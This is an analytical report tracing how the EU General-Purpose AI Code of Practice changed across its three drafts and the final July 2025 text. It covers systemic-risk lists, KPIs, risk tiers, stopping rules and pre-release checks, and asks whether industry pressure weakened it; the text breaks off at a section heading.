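# How the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI changed between drafts, and whether it was weakened to win signatures

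## What the Code is and what signing it does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose AI models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models are among the most capable in the world. Critics say the experts cut back the Safety and Security chapter under industry pressure so that companies would sign.

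How much it would matter if the Code had been weakened depends on its legal effect. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the Code bind providers whether or not they sign.

### The duties behind the Code

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI in particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market a "provider". The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules use 10^23 arithmetic operations of training compute as a rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose.

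Providers of a smaller class of models, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have extra duties. According to the European Commission, these models match or exceed the most advanced ones and have a significant impact on the EU market. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for counting as general-purpose. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations.

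Article 53 requires all providers to document the model for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four briefly worded duties for models with systemic risk, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

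Those four points leave open how much testing is enough, whether anyone outside the company must look at the results, and how much risk should stop a release. The Code exists to fill that gap, which is why its wording was worth disputing.

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of a code, which should aim to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". The article gives participants unequal roles. The AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and independent experts "may support the process". The process was therefore designed to allow companies some influence, so evidence that they had a say does not by itself show that anything went wrong.

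### What a signature brings

A code has legal effect only once the authorities have judged it adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Since then, providers that follow the Code have been able to rely on it to show compliance.

Signing the Code does not give a company a safe harbour. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in the objectives of its Safety and Security chapter that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, a signatory could follow every measure and still be in breach, and a company that never signed could be in full compliance. The Code is a stopgap until harmonised standards exist. These are technical norms that European standards bodies write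 at the Commission's request, and a company that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the law.

Signing has practical benefits. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. When it sets a fine, it may also count commitments that a company has carried out as a mitigating factor. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office also promised that, for the year from 2 August 2025, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite signatories to sign again if the text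 is updated.

A provider that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. The same applies to any chapter a provider does not sign. The European Commission notes on its web page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must therefore prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

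If companies that refuse to sign the Code are still measured against it in the gap analysis, a weaker Code lowers the standard for them too.

Defenders of the final text can fairly point out that the Code cannot reduce what the Act requires. According to the European Commission, the Code neither creates nor extends obligations, and the preamble to its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that a missing measure does not release a provider from its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Deleting a measure from the Code therefore leaves the legal duties in Article 55 unchanged. It probably still matters a good deal in practice, because an authority that has promised to check signatories against the Code has little reason to look for what the Code leaves out.

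While the experts were writing, the Commission also had two ways to go beyond a voluntary code. It could approve a code by implementing act (secondary legislation on which a committee of member states votes), which would give it "general validity" across the EU. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself that would bind all providers.

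The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, removed the power to grant codes general validity and left only the power to write common rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Lawmakers explained in recital 41 that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity, so approving them by implementing act is not strictly necessary (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

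In the spring of 2025, though, both powers were available. Refusing to sign gave a company leverage but not a veto, because if the Code failed, the company risked facing rules it had not helped write. The Commission's alternative may not have looked very credible, however, since common rules would have needed the backing of national governments and little time was left to draft them.

### From a three-government paper to a published Code

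Codes of practice came into the AI Act late. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the member states and the European Parliament each proposed rules for such models, but neither version relied on codes of practice. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models (then the usual name for general-purpose models), according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They also wanted no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

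The Code that critics say was weakened appears to originate in the paper's proposal to use codes instead of hard rules. Lawmakers adopted the codes but attached them to binding duties with fines. The negotiations were private, so the link between the paper and Article 56 is an inference, though a strong one.

The Act allowed nine months for drafting, with a deadline of 2 May 2025. The AI Office opened a consultation on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September. Each draft then went through a round of written comments and meetings, including workshops for providers only.

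| Version | Date | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures | 354 survey responses |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages; commitments, measures and key performance indicators (KPIs) | 336 survey responses |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents; 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk; no KPIs | Comments until 30 March 2025 |
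| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters | Opened for signature |

When the first draft appeared, the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) still gave May 2025 as the date of the closing plenary. The final text came almost ten weeks after the legal deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply. It followed the third draft by four months, the longest interval in the process, and the public saw no new version in that time. The experts behind the Code had said that their drafts were provisional, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) called each one a work in progress. Removing a rule between drafts therefore did not break a promise, but the removal still needs a reason.

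The thirteen experts served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and this report calls them all "the chairs". Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, with Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, led the group on technical mitigation, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. The Safety and Security chapter lists the nine chairs of the last three groups as its authors.

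The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter, and did not pay them. The chairs did not need consensus, so they could write rules that most participants disliked. But their text would have no effect unless the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate and companies signed it. The chairs also signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval, so the people who know best why a given rule was removed mostly cannot explain it in public.

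### Why the floor matters

The safety floor is the minimum that every developer in scope must do for safety. It matters more for some of the dangers in the Safety and Security chapter than it does for many products, because those dangers depend much less on how the typical company behaves.

Suppose ten companies have models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nine block such requests and guard their models against theft, but the tenth does neither. Anyone who wants the help can go to the tenth, so the other nine companies' precautions add very little protection. When a single misused, stolen or uncontrolled model is enough for a disaster, overall protection is close to the level of the laggard, the developer that does least. This argument works only if the laggard's model is about as capable as the others, and it applies much less well to harms that build up across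 many models and users, such as discrimination.

The American research centre CSET describes the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". Such a standard can fail by being too low or by not covering the developer that most needs it. If the Code were purely voluntary, the drafters would have to trade one failure against the other, since each strict rule would give that developer a reason not to sign. The AI Act eases this dilemma because a company that does not sign is still subject to Article 55. How much it helps depends on whether the AI Office can hold such a company to the same standard without the Code, which is hard to know in advance.

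### Three claims inside one charge

Complaints about the Code tend to arrive as a single story. Torchio and Goodger, researchers at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, tell much of it: Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, find "significant concessions", above all in the last months, and describe companies that repeatedly threatened not to sign. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, drew a different moral from the same premise. In a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Benifei argued that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the result. Three claims are in play, and each could be true without the next:

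1. The safety text got weaker between the drafts and the final version.
2. Pressure from companies caused the weakening.
3. The aim was to win signatures, and the least willing company set the level.

One version of the Code is weaker than another if it demands less of a company, by dropping a duty, widening an exemption, or replacing a fixed figure with the company's own judgement. A shorter version is not necessarily weaker. The chairs dropped all KPIs from the third draft, but wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" in exchange. Some changes can also weaken the text while others strengthen it. Torchio and Goodger regret the loss of whistleblower protections but welcome the end of a two-tier list of risks.

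It is harder to establish that companies' objections caused the changes. Some rules disappeared after companies objected to them, which suggests influence, but the chairs had other reasons to cut. The Code could not go beyond the AI Act, hundreds of other participants were commenting, and the chairs described their work on the third draft as streamlining and simplifying. Showing causation requires cases where the text moved towards what companies had asked for and these other reasons do not explain the move.

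The claim that the Code was weakened to win signatures concerns both motive and degree. Drafters may accept a company's objection because it is correct or because they want the company to sign, and the resulting text can look the same. Saying that the least willing company set the level of the requirements is a much stronger claim than saying that companies in general got concessions. It implies that even the least willing company could accept the text, and Meta's refusal to sign any chapter is evidence against that. The chairs may instead have aimed at the least willing company they thought they could still persuade.

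## Which risks companies had to assess, draft by draft

In every version of the Code, a company first identifies the systemic risks of its model, and most of its later work covers only those risks. It describes how each one could lead to harm, tests the model for it and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. The chairs could therefore weaken the Code by shortening the list of risks companies had to assess, even if they left the safeguards unchanged.

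Each version has a fixed list of risks that every signatory must assess, whatever it thinks of its own model, and looser wording about other risks. In the table, "fixed" marks a risk on that version's list.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
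| Manipulation | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Loss of control | Fixed | Fixed, as "loss of human oversight" | Fixed | Fixed |
| Automated AI research | Fixed, as a risk of its own | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Fixed | Fixed | For "potential consideration" | Company must draw on it when compiling its own list |
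| Privacy | Company may add it | Company must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Company must draw on it |
| Major accidents, critical infrastructure | Company may add them | Company must consider them | For "potential consideration" | Company must draw on them |
| Child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent | Open question | Company must consider them | For "potential consideration" | Company must draw on them |
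| Number of fixed risks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

### How six risks became four

In the November 2024 draft, the chairs described each of the six risks in a few lines at most. They also asked readers open questions about some of the hardest choices, including what makes a risk systemic and how to treat AI-generated child abuse material.

Two early critics objected more to which risks the chairs had chosen than to how many. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights organisation, complained that the chairs had neglected proven risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, warned in its *EU AI Act* comments on the same draft that work on the listed categories would leave better-evidenced risks short of resources.

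A month later, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) cut the list to five by folding automated AI research into another item. It kept discrimination, giving as examples a model that many organisations use for high-stakes automated decisions and a model that passes illegal patterns of bias to the many products built on it. It excluded intentional misuse from this risk. The first draft had allowed companies to add other risks, but under the second they committed to considering a further group, which included privacy, surveillance, abuse imagery, and the failures that could follow if whole systems came to rely on a few models.

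The bigger change came in the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025. The chairs moved discrimination off the fixed list and into an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which also listed privacy, infrastructure and abuse imagery. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group in three of the working groups, objected that the chairs had downgraded fundamental rights to "optional". In *Human rights are universal not optional*, published by Tech Policy Press, a critic called the range of optional risks "shockingly broad".

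The third draft required a company to assess one of these other risks if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, so "optional" is a little too strong. But the company did not have to look for such risks, and it would foresee few of them without looking. It had to consult the appendix only "as appropriate".

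A risk removed from the fixed list also lost protection in later steps. Companies had to define risk tiers only for the four fixed risks, and CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that outside assessors would look only at risks the company itself had identified.

### What happened to automated AI research

In the first draft, the chairs wrote that using models for AI research could greatly increase the pace of AI development, with unpredictable results. The second draft made this an example of lost human oversight, though it still mentioned acceleration. The third draft dropped acceleration and kept the concern that models doing research autonomously might bring about new high-risk models without adequate safeguards. The final Code lists a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one possible cause of loss of control, and includes the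 ability to automate AI research in a separate list of capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk.

The chairs explained the reshuffle in the second draft by saying that a capability is not a risk in itself, and that automating research is a capability. But the reshuffle also dropped the harm they had originally described. If a model doubled the speed at which a company's researchers worked while those researchers stayed in charge, the first draft would have required the company to assess that acceleration as a systemic risk. Under the final Code, the company could probably complete its assessment by showing that people can still direct, modify and shut down the model.

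### The argument over "specific to"

The dispute over discrimination is about whether it fits the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

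The chairs relied on the first condition, writing that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Read strictly, that condition excludes discrimination, because much weaker models are also biased.

CDT called this an extra hurdle that the Act does not contain. It pointed to Recital 110, in the Act's introductory text, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. It also noted that the serious incidents companies must report under Article 55 include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and that Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own rules where technical standards neglect those rights. CDT argued, in effect, that a code should not be free to neglect them either. It also argued that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, so an ordinary bias becomes systemic once thousands of products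 inherit it.

More than a dozen organisations and academics, including the children's-rights group 5Rights Foundation and the think tank The Future Society, made the same argument to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Some of the Act's negotiators also rejected the narrow reading in a letter published on 25 March 2025. They came from the Parliament and the Spanish presidency, which had led the talks for the member states.

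The wording of the Act supports the chairs more than these critics acknowledged. A recital can guide how an article is read but cannot override it, and lawmakers' later accounts of what they meant do not change the words they adopted. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also want regulators to treat large-scale discrimination as systemic. But unlike CDT, which blamed the chairs, they fault the legislators for defining systemic risk too narrowly in the Act by tying it to the most advanced models.

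Even so, the chairs did not apply the strict test evenly. As Hacker and colleagues observe, large-scale manipulation can also come from many kinds of model, yet it stayed on the fixed list. The chairs could answer that more capable models are better at targeted persuasion over a long conversation, while bias does not increase with capability in the same way. CDT disputed the claim about bias, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. That research covers only one dialect, but it suggests that some discrimination grows with scale.

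Three months earlier, in the second draft, the chairs had included discrimination among the five fixed risks. They listed the considerations behind their choice. The first was whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and another was whether a company could assess it at the level of the model. The Act did not change between December and March, so it cannot fully explain why the chairs removed discrimination. They may have been correcting a hasty judgement, since they had little time to write the second draft.

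### Who should answer for rights risks

The chairs stressed that the risks they had removed from the list were serious, but argued that other laws dealt with them better: the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers the largest digital gatekeepers. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they also argued that other companies use general-purpose models in ways the developer doesn't know about, so those companies should be responsible when an application infringes rights.

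This argument has some merit, because whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the job, the applicants and what the employer does with the scores, and the developer of the underlying model sees none of that. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that also signed the civil-society letter, supported the opposing view with a comparison to cars, where regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying each vehicle model that uses it.

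CDT went through the other laws one at a time and found gaps in each:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to AI systems in particular uses. A product can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the categories that trigger them. Even for high-risk systems, the duty to manage risks covers only those that the system's own developer can reasonably reduce.
- Under the GDPR, regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data at all, and European data protection authorities have left companies to choose among possible safeguards.
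- The DSA requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The DMA applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

Hacker and colleagues cite the recent case of the Grok chatbot, which produced intimate images without consent at scale on the social network X. X is large enough for the DSA to apply, but a developer that sold the same model to a thousand small websites would not have to assess the risks under that law.

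Gaps elsewhere do not prove that the Code should have filled them. CDT's stronger argument is that companies building on a model would have lacked the information they needed to meet their responsibilities. The third draft required developers to document how they checked their training data for bias and unsuitable content, but not to share that documentation with those companies.

The chairs also said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using", according to an explainer published with the third draft and quoted in *Civil society's urgent warning*. The letter's signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child abuse content. If so, the fixed list moved towards what companies already assessed. Making a rule easy to follow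 is a legitimate aim, but the signatories suspected that the change was made to win signatures. They wrote that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", but offered no evidence of this motive beyond the draft itself.

The AI Office had a different concern, unrelated to what companies wanted. In a box inserted in the second draft, it noted that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that never sign, so the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines. That is hard to reconcile with Article 56, under which codes are expected to identify the systemic risks. But the logic is sound, because otherwise a voluntary document would define a term in a binding law. The warning may have encouraged the chairs to stay close to the wording of Article 3(65), though they kept the list in the Code.

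### Whether the final list is narrower

In July 2025 Samwald and colleagues kept the four fixed risks but rewrote the rules for identifying others. A signatory must now compile its own list of risks from the model that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, critical infrastructure and child abuse material, and two new ones, public mental health and the concentration of power. It must also consider incidents, near misses, similar models and relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Those risks need scenarios and a full analysis, as the fixed four do.

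If the comparison is with the third draft, Torchio and Goodger have a good case for welcoming the end of the two-tier list. Companies now have to search for risks rather than wait for them to become foreseeable. The chairs also took up some of the critics' points. The analysis now gives more weight to risks that grow with a model's reach, and the list of possible sources of risk now includes capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights.

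In effect, the final text still has two levels. Four risks are on every company's list from the start, and all the others have to qualify. The final text also keeps the condition that critics attacked in March, because it makes being specific to high-impact capabilities an "essential characteristic" of a systemic risk. This lets companies decide whether discrimination qualifies, a choice they did not have in the first two drafts. A company could put discrimination on its initial list, look at reported incidents, note that small, old models are biased as well, and conclude in good faith that the risk is not systemic. Another company, impressed by the research on dialect, could reach the opposite conclusion about a very similar model.

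Whether the final Code is weaker than the drafts therefore depends on the risk. Privacy, infrastructure and abuse imagery were never on a fixed list, and the final Code gives them at least as much weight as any draft did. It gives discrimination less weight than the first two drafts but more than the third, which is roughly what Gilbert + Tobin mean when they write that the final version tries to "split the difference". Overall, the treatment of discrimination was still weakened. According to IAPP, Axel Voss, one of the members of the European Parliament who had followed the Code, wrote after its publication that the group still felt it narrowed the scope of the Act.

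The chairs cut much less from the risks where one careless developer could do the most damage. They kept cyber offence on the list throughout and widened the definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from weapons attacks in the first two drafts to attacks and accidents in the last two. The definition of manipulation narrowed and then widened again. The first draft included disinformation and loss of trust in the media. The third covered only distortion that leads people into decisions they would not otherwise have made and is likely to cause significant large-scale harm. The chairs dropped that test from the final Code, which covers strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, when it targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

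## What companies had to do internally, draft by draft

Once a company has its list of systemic risks, it must decide how much risk is too much, test the model, protect it from theft and keep its own rules up to date. The company records this work in two documents. Its Safety and Security Framework is a policy covering all its models with systemic risk, and a Model Report describes the risks and safeguards of a single model for the AI Office.

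The chairs kept six main internal duties in all four texts, but changed what most of them demanded.

| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code | Change from second draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set risk tiers | Spread over several measures | Every risk has a tier "considered unacceptable" | Company applies "pre-defined systemic risk acceptance criteria" | Tiers must be "measurable" | Mostly kept |
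| Stop if risk is too high | Decision process, in less detail | Company writes down when it "will not proceed" | Assessment serves "to inform the decision" | Company "will only proceed" if risks are acceptable | Tightened |
| Check the model before release | "Continuous" assessment | Before and during training, and before internal use | "At appropriate points" | "Lighter-touch" tests, then a full assessment before sale | Loosened |
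| Test to a high standard | "Best-in-class" practices | "State-of-the-art", with numeric targets | "State-of-the-art", no targets | "At least state-of-the-art", no targets | Standard kept, effort targets removed |
| Protect model weights | No set level | "In line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | "At least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | Company sets a "Security Goal" above a minimum | Loosened |
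| Review the Framework | Required, in less detail | Every six months | Required | Every 12 months, or sooner with reason | Loosened on frequency |

The first draft was the vaguest. Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists continuous assessment and best-in-class evaluation among the draft's requirements, and many respondents asked the chairs what such terms meant. The chairs answered in notes throughout the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where they described what they had changed and often why. The final chapter has no such notes, so the reasons for the last changes mostly have to be inferred.

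### The numeric targets

In the second draft, the chairs attached key performance indicators (KPIs) to many of the measures. They labelled each one "potential" and called the set preliminary, so no company ever had to meet them. But they wrote that they expected the final version to be more detailed, especially in its KPIs. Several targets were higher for evidence about a model's most serious risks, those in the highest tier the company itself had defined.

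| What the KPI measured | Highest risk tier | Lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations using state-of-the-art methods | 80% | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent on elicitation, compared with the company's largest non-safety project | 75% | 33% |
| Share of evaluations re-run every six months | 100% | 50% |
| Share of evaluations that someone had reproduced | 50% | No target |
| Share of risks monitored after release | 75%, by three or more methods | 50%, by one or more methods |

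Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools, training it further or switching off its refusals. Without it, a poor test result may reflect the testers' lack of effort rather than the model's limits.

Other targets applied to all tiers. Three quarters of the evaluations in a Model Report had to have high internal and external validity, meaning that the result was sound within the test and a fair guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. Larger companies were to spend 10 per cent of their research hours on exploratory safety research, such as open-ended attempts to find dangers nobody had predicted. They were also to share three new evaluation tools, each with at least five other developers or evaluators.

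These targets were demanding. For a company with 400 researchers whose largest non-safety project took 40,000 engineering hours, the elicitation target for its highest risk tier would be 30,000 hours, or about 19 engineers working for a year. The exploratory target would be the equivalent of 40 full-time researchers.

The chairs dropped the KPIs from the draft that the European Commission published in March 2025 and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The only reason they printed was that the reporting commitments were now sharper. That reason is weak, because a report shows what a company did, but without a target readers cannot tell whether it did enough. At least one large developer had complained that the commitments were too prescriptive and would lock in practices that were still changing fast. In the drafting principles printed in both drafts, the chairs had also warned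 against unnecessary proxy metrics and measures that companies could get around.

Whether the removal lowered the duties depends on the target. Many of the 100 per cent targets added no duty. One, for example, tracked the percentage of a company's risks that had an unacceptable tier, but the measure above it already required such a tier for every risk. One KPI about copies of model weights appears under two different measures, which suggests that the chairs had to work quickly.

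The targets for evaluation quality may even have been weaker than the duties they were meant to measure, since requiring 80 per cent of evaluations to be state of the art allows a fifth to fall short. Samwald and colleagues included no such allowance in the final chapter, which requires rigorous methods for every evaluation in a full risk assessment. It would be hard to argue that removing the percentage weakened this duty. The percentage was not very precise either, because somebody still had to judge which methods counted as state of the art.

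A few KPIs were poor measures. One required a company's assessments of its own Framework to "yield a positive result", which rewarded companies for assessing themselves leniently. The elicitation target was measured in hours, which rewarded slow work, and a company could lower it by splitting its largest project in two. The draft also didn't specify what its "average percentage" was an average of. If it was an average over evaluations, the imaginary company would need 600,000 hours for 20 evaluations, which the chairs can hardly have intended.

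Even so, nothing in the final Code fully replaces the effort targets, which tied safety spending to the rest of the company's work and didn't depend on the company's opinion of whether it had done enough. The final text requires "adequate" staffing and computing budgets and resources "appropriate" to the risk. A conscientious company will take those words to require a lot, but a less careful one probably won't. The biggest loss is probably the target of 10 per cent for exploratory research, which the final Code reduces to a requirement that model evaluations include some open-ended testing.

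The chairs may have had a legal reason to drop that target. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate models and reduce risks but doesn't obviously require them to fund research. The chairs didn't give this reason, however, and a better-designed spending target might have been possible.

Some of the KPIs' content survived in another form. One KPI in the second draft had larger companies appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent, with enough staff. The final Code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, it gives risk monitoring to a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development. Companies may organise themselves differently.

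### Risk tiers and the decision to stop

A risk tier is a level of danger that a company defines in advance so that it knows what to do when a model reaches it. For example, a company might define a tier for models that can help an untrained person produce a known pathogen, and list the safeguards those models need.

Under the second draft, a company had to define tiers for each risk it identified, including one at which it would consider the risk unacceptable, possibly in the absence of safeguards. It had to justify its choice, describe the safeguards for each tier and say where they were likely to fail. If no adequate safeguard existed yet, it had to say so where appropriate. It had to estimate when it would reach each tier it had not yet reached. Where possible, tiers were to be on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories".

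By March the commitment referred to acceptance criteria, although companies still had to separate acceptable from unacceptable tiers, according to a summary by Lexis+. The final Code drops the term "unacceptable tier" but still requires companies to explain how they use their tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The final wording is stricter in some ways. Companies must define tiers by what the model can do, in terms they can measure, and at least one tier must be one the current model has not reached. They must judge the model's overall risk as well as each risk separately, which matters if several moderate risks add up to a serious one. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but a company may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

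Other parts became looser, though most of the duty remained. The forecasts now cover only when the company expects to exceed the highest tier its existing models have reached. The common scale is also gone, so the AI Office will find it harder to tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "high" risk, and a company with lax tiers will stand out less. But the second draft required comparability only "where possible", and in both texts companies set their own thresholds.

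The requirements for a company that crosses that line became clearly stricter. Under the second draft, a company committed to "detailing in their Framework conditions under which further development and deployment" would stop for lack of safeguards. Read closely, this commits the company to writing down a rule. The chairs added in notes that companies did not have to seek outside input on such decisions and only had to disclose whether they did. The third draft's commitment was weaker still. It only required the company to use its risk assessment "to inform" the decision, and it left the details to the measures.

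In the final Code, a company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take steps before going on. These include holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and then assessing the risks again from the beginning.

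The chairs replaced a promise to have a stopping rule with the rule itself. Among the internal duties, this change is the strongest evidence against the claim that the whole chapter got weaker. How strict the rule is depends on the company, which sets the criteria and applies them to itself. To guard against lenient judgements, the company must justify its criteria in the Framework and give the AI Office detailed reasons for each release.

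### Checks before release

The second draft tied checks to fixed stages in a model's life. The chairs said they wanted to specify milestones "beyond the generic 'continuous'" of the first draft. Before the final training run, a company had to have a Framework and evaluators ready to work. During training, it had to assess risks at preset milestones, such as each time effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency) grew two- to four-fold. If the results suggested that the model was near a high risk tier, the company had to collect more evidence before going further.

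The final Code keeps checks during development, but the company chooses the "trigger points" for them and explains its choices in its Framework. Trigger points can depend on time, compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model. These tests may be automated and don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the company must assess the model more broadly or more deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

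This is a looser duty, but a reasonable way to divide the effort. Full evaluations are slow, and a developer who must run one at every milestone may set fewer milestones. The weakness is that the text sets no minimum number of trigger points, so a company could comply by testing weekly or by testing only a handful of times over a run.

The deadline for the Framework also moved, so a company no longer needs one before the final training run. It must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that a model falls into the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The practical difference could be small, because a company that knows early that its model will pass the threshold may have to act during training anyway.

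The bigger loss concerns models that a company uses internally before putting them on the market. The second draft required an assessment before deployment "internally or externally", with evaluations, safeguards and complete documentation. The final Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and again if something later undermines the assessment's conclusions, but it does not expressly require one before the company's own staff start using the model.

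Internal use can be dangerous. If engineers let a model write research code with access to company systems, the company could begin to lose control of it months before release. The final Code partly covers this risk by defining "use" to include use by the company itself, so the stopping rule applies to internal use. A company must therefore decide that the risk is acceptable, but it may do so with much less evidence than the second draft required.

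One possible reason for the change is that the AI Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. But the chairs wrote in the final chapter's recitals that risk management should cover development before a model reaches the market, citing recitals 114 and 115 of the Act. The law therefore probably allowed them to keep the check.

The second draft required companies to reassess a model's risks at least every six months after release, even if the model had not changed, because testing methods and the world around the model might have changed. The final Code keeps the six-month interval for updated Model Reports on a company's most capable models, with exceptions, mainly for models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. A company must still update the report if better evaluation methods or a serious incident undermine its earlier conclusions,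 so the chairs mostly replaced a timetable with a duty to react. This avoids pointless work but relies on the company to notice when an update is needed.

### The quality of testing

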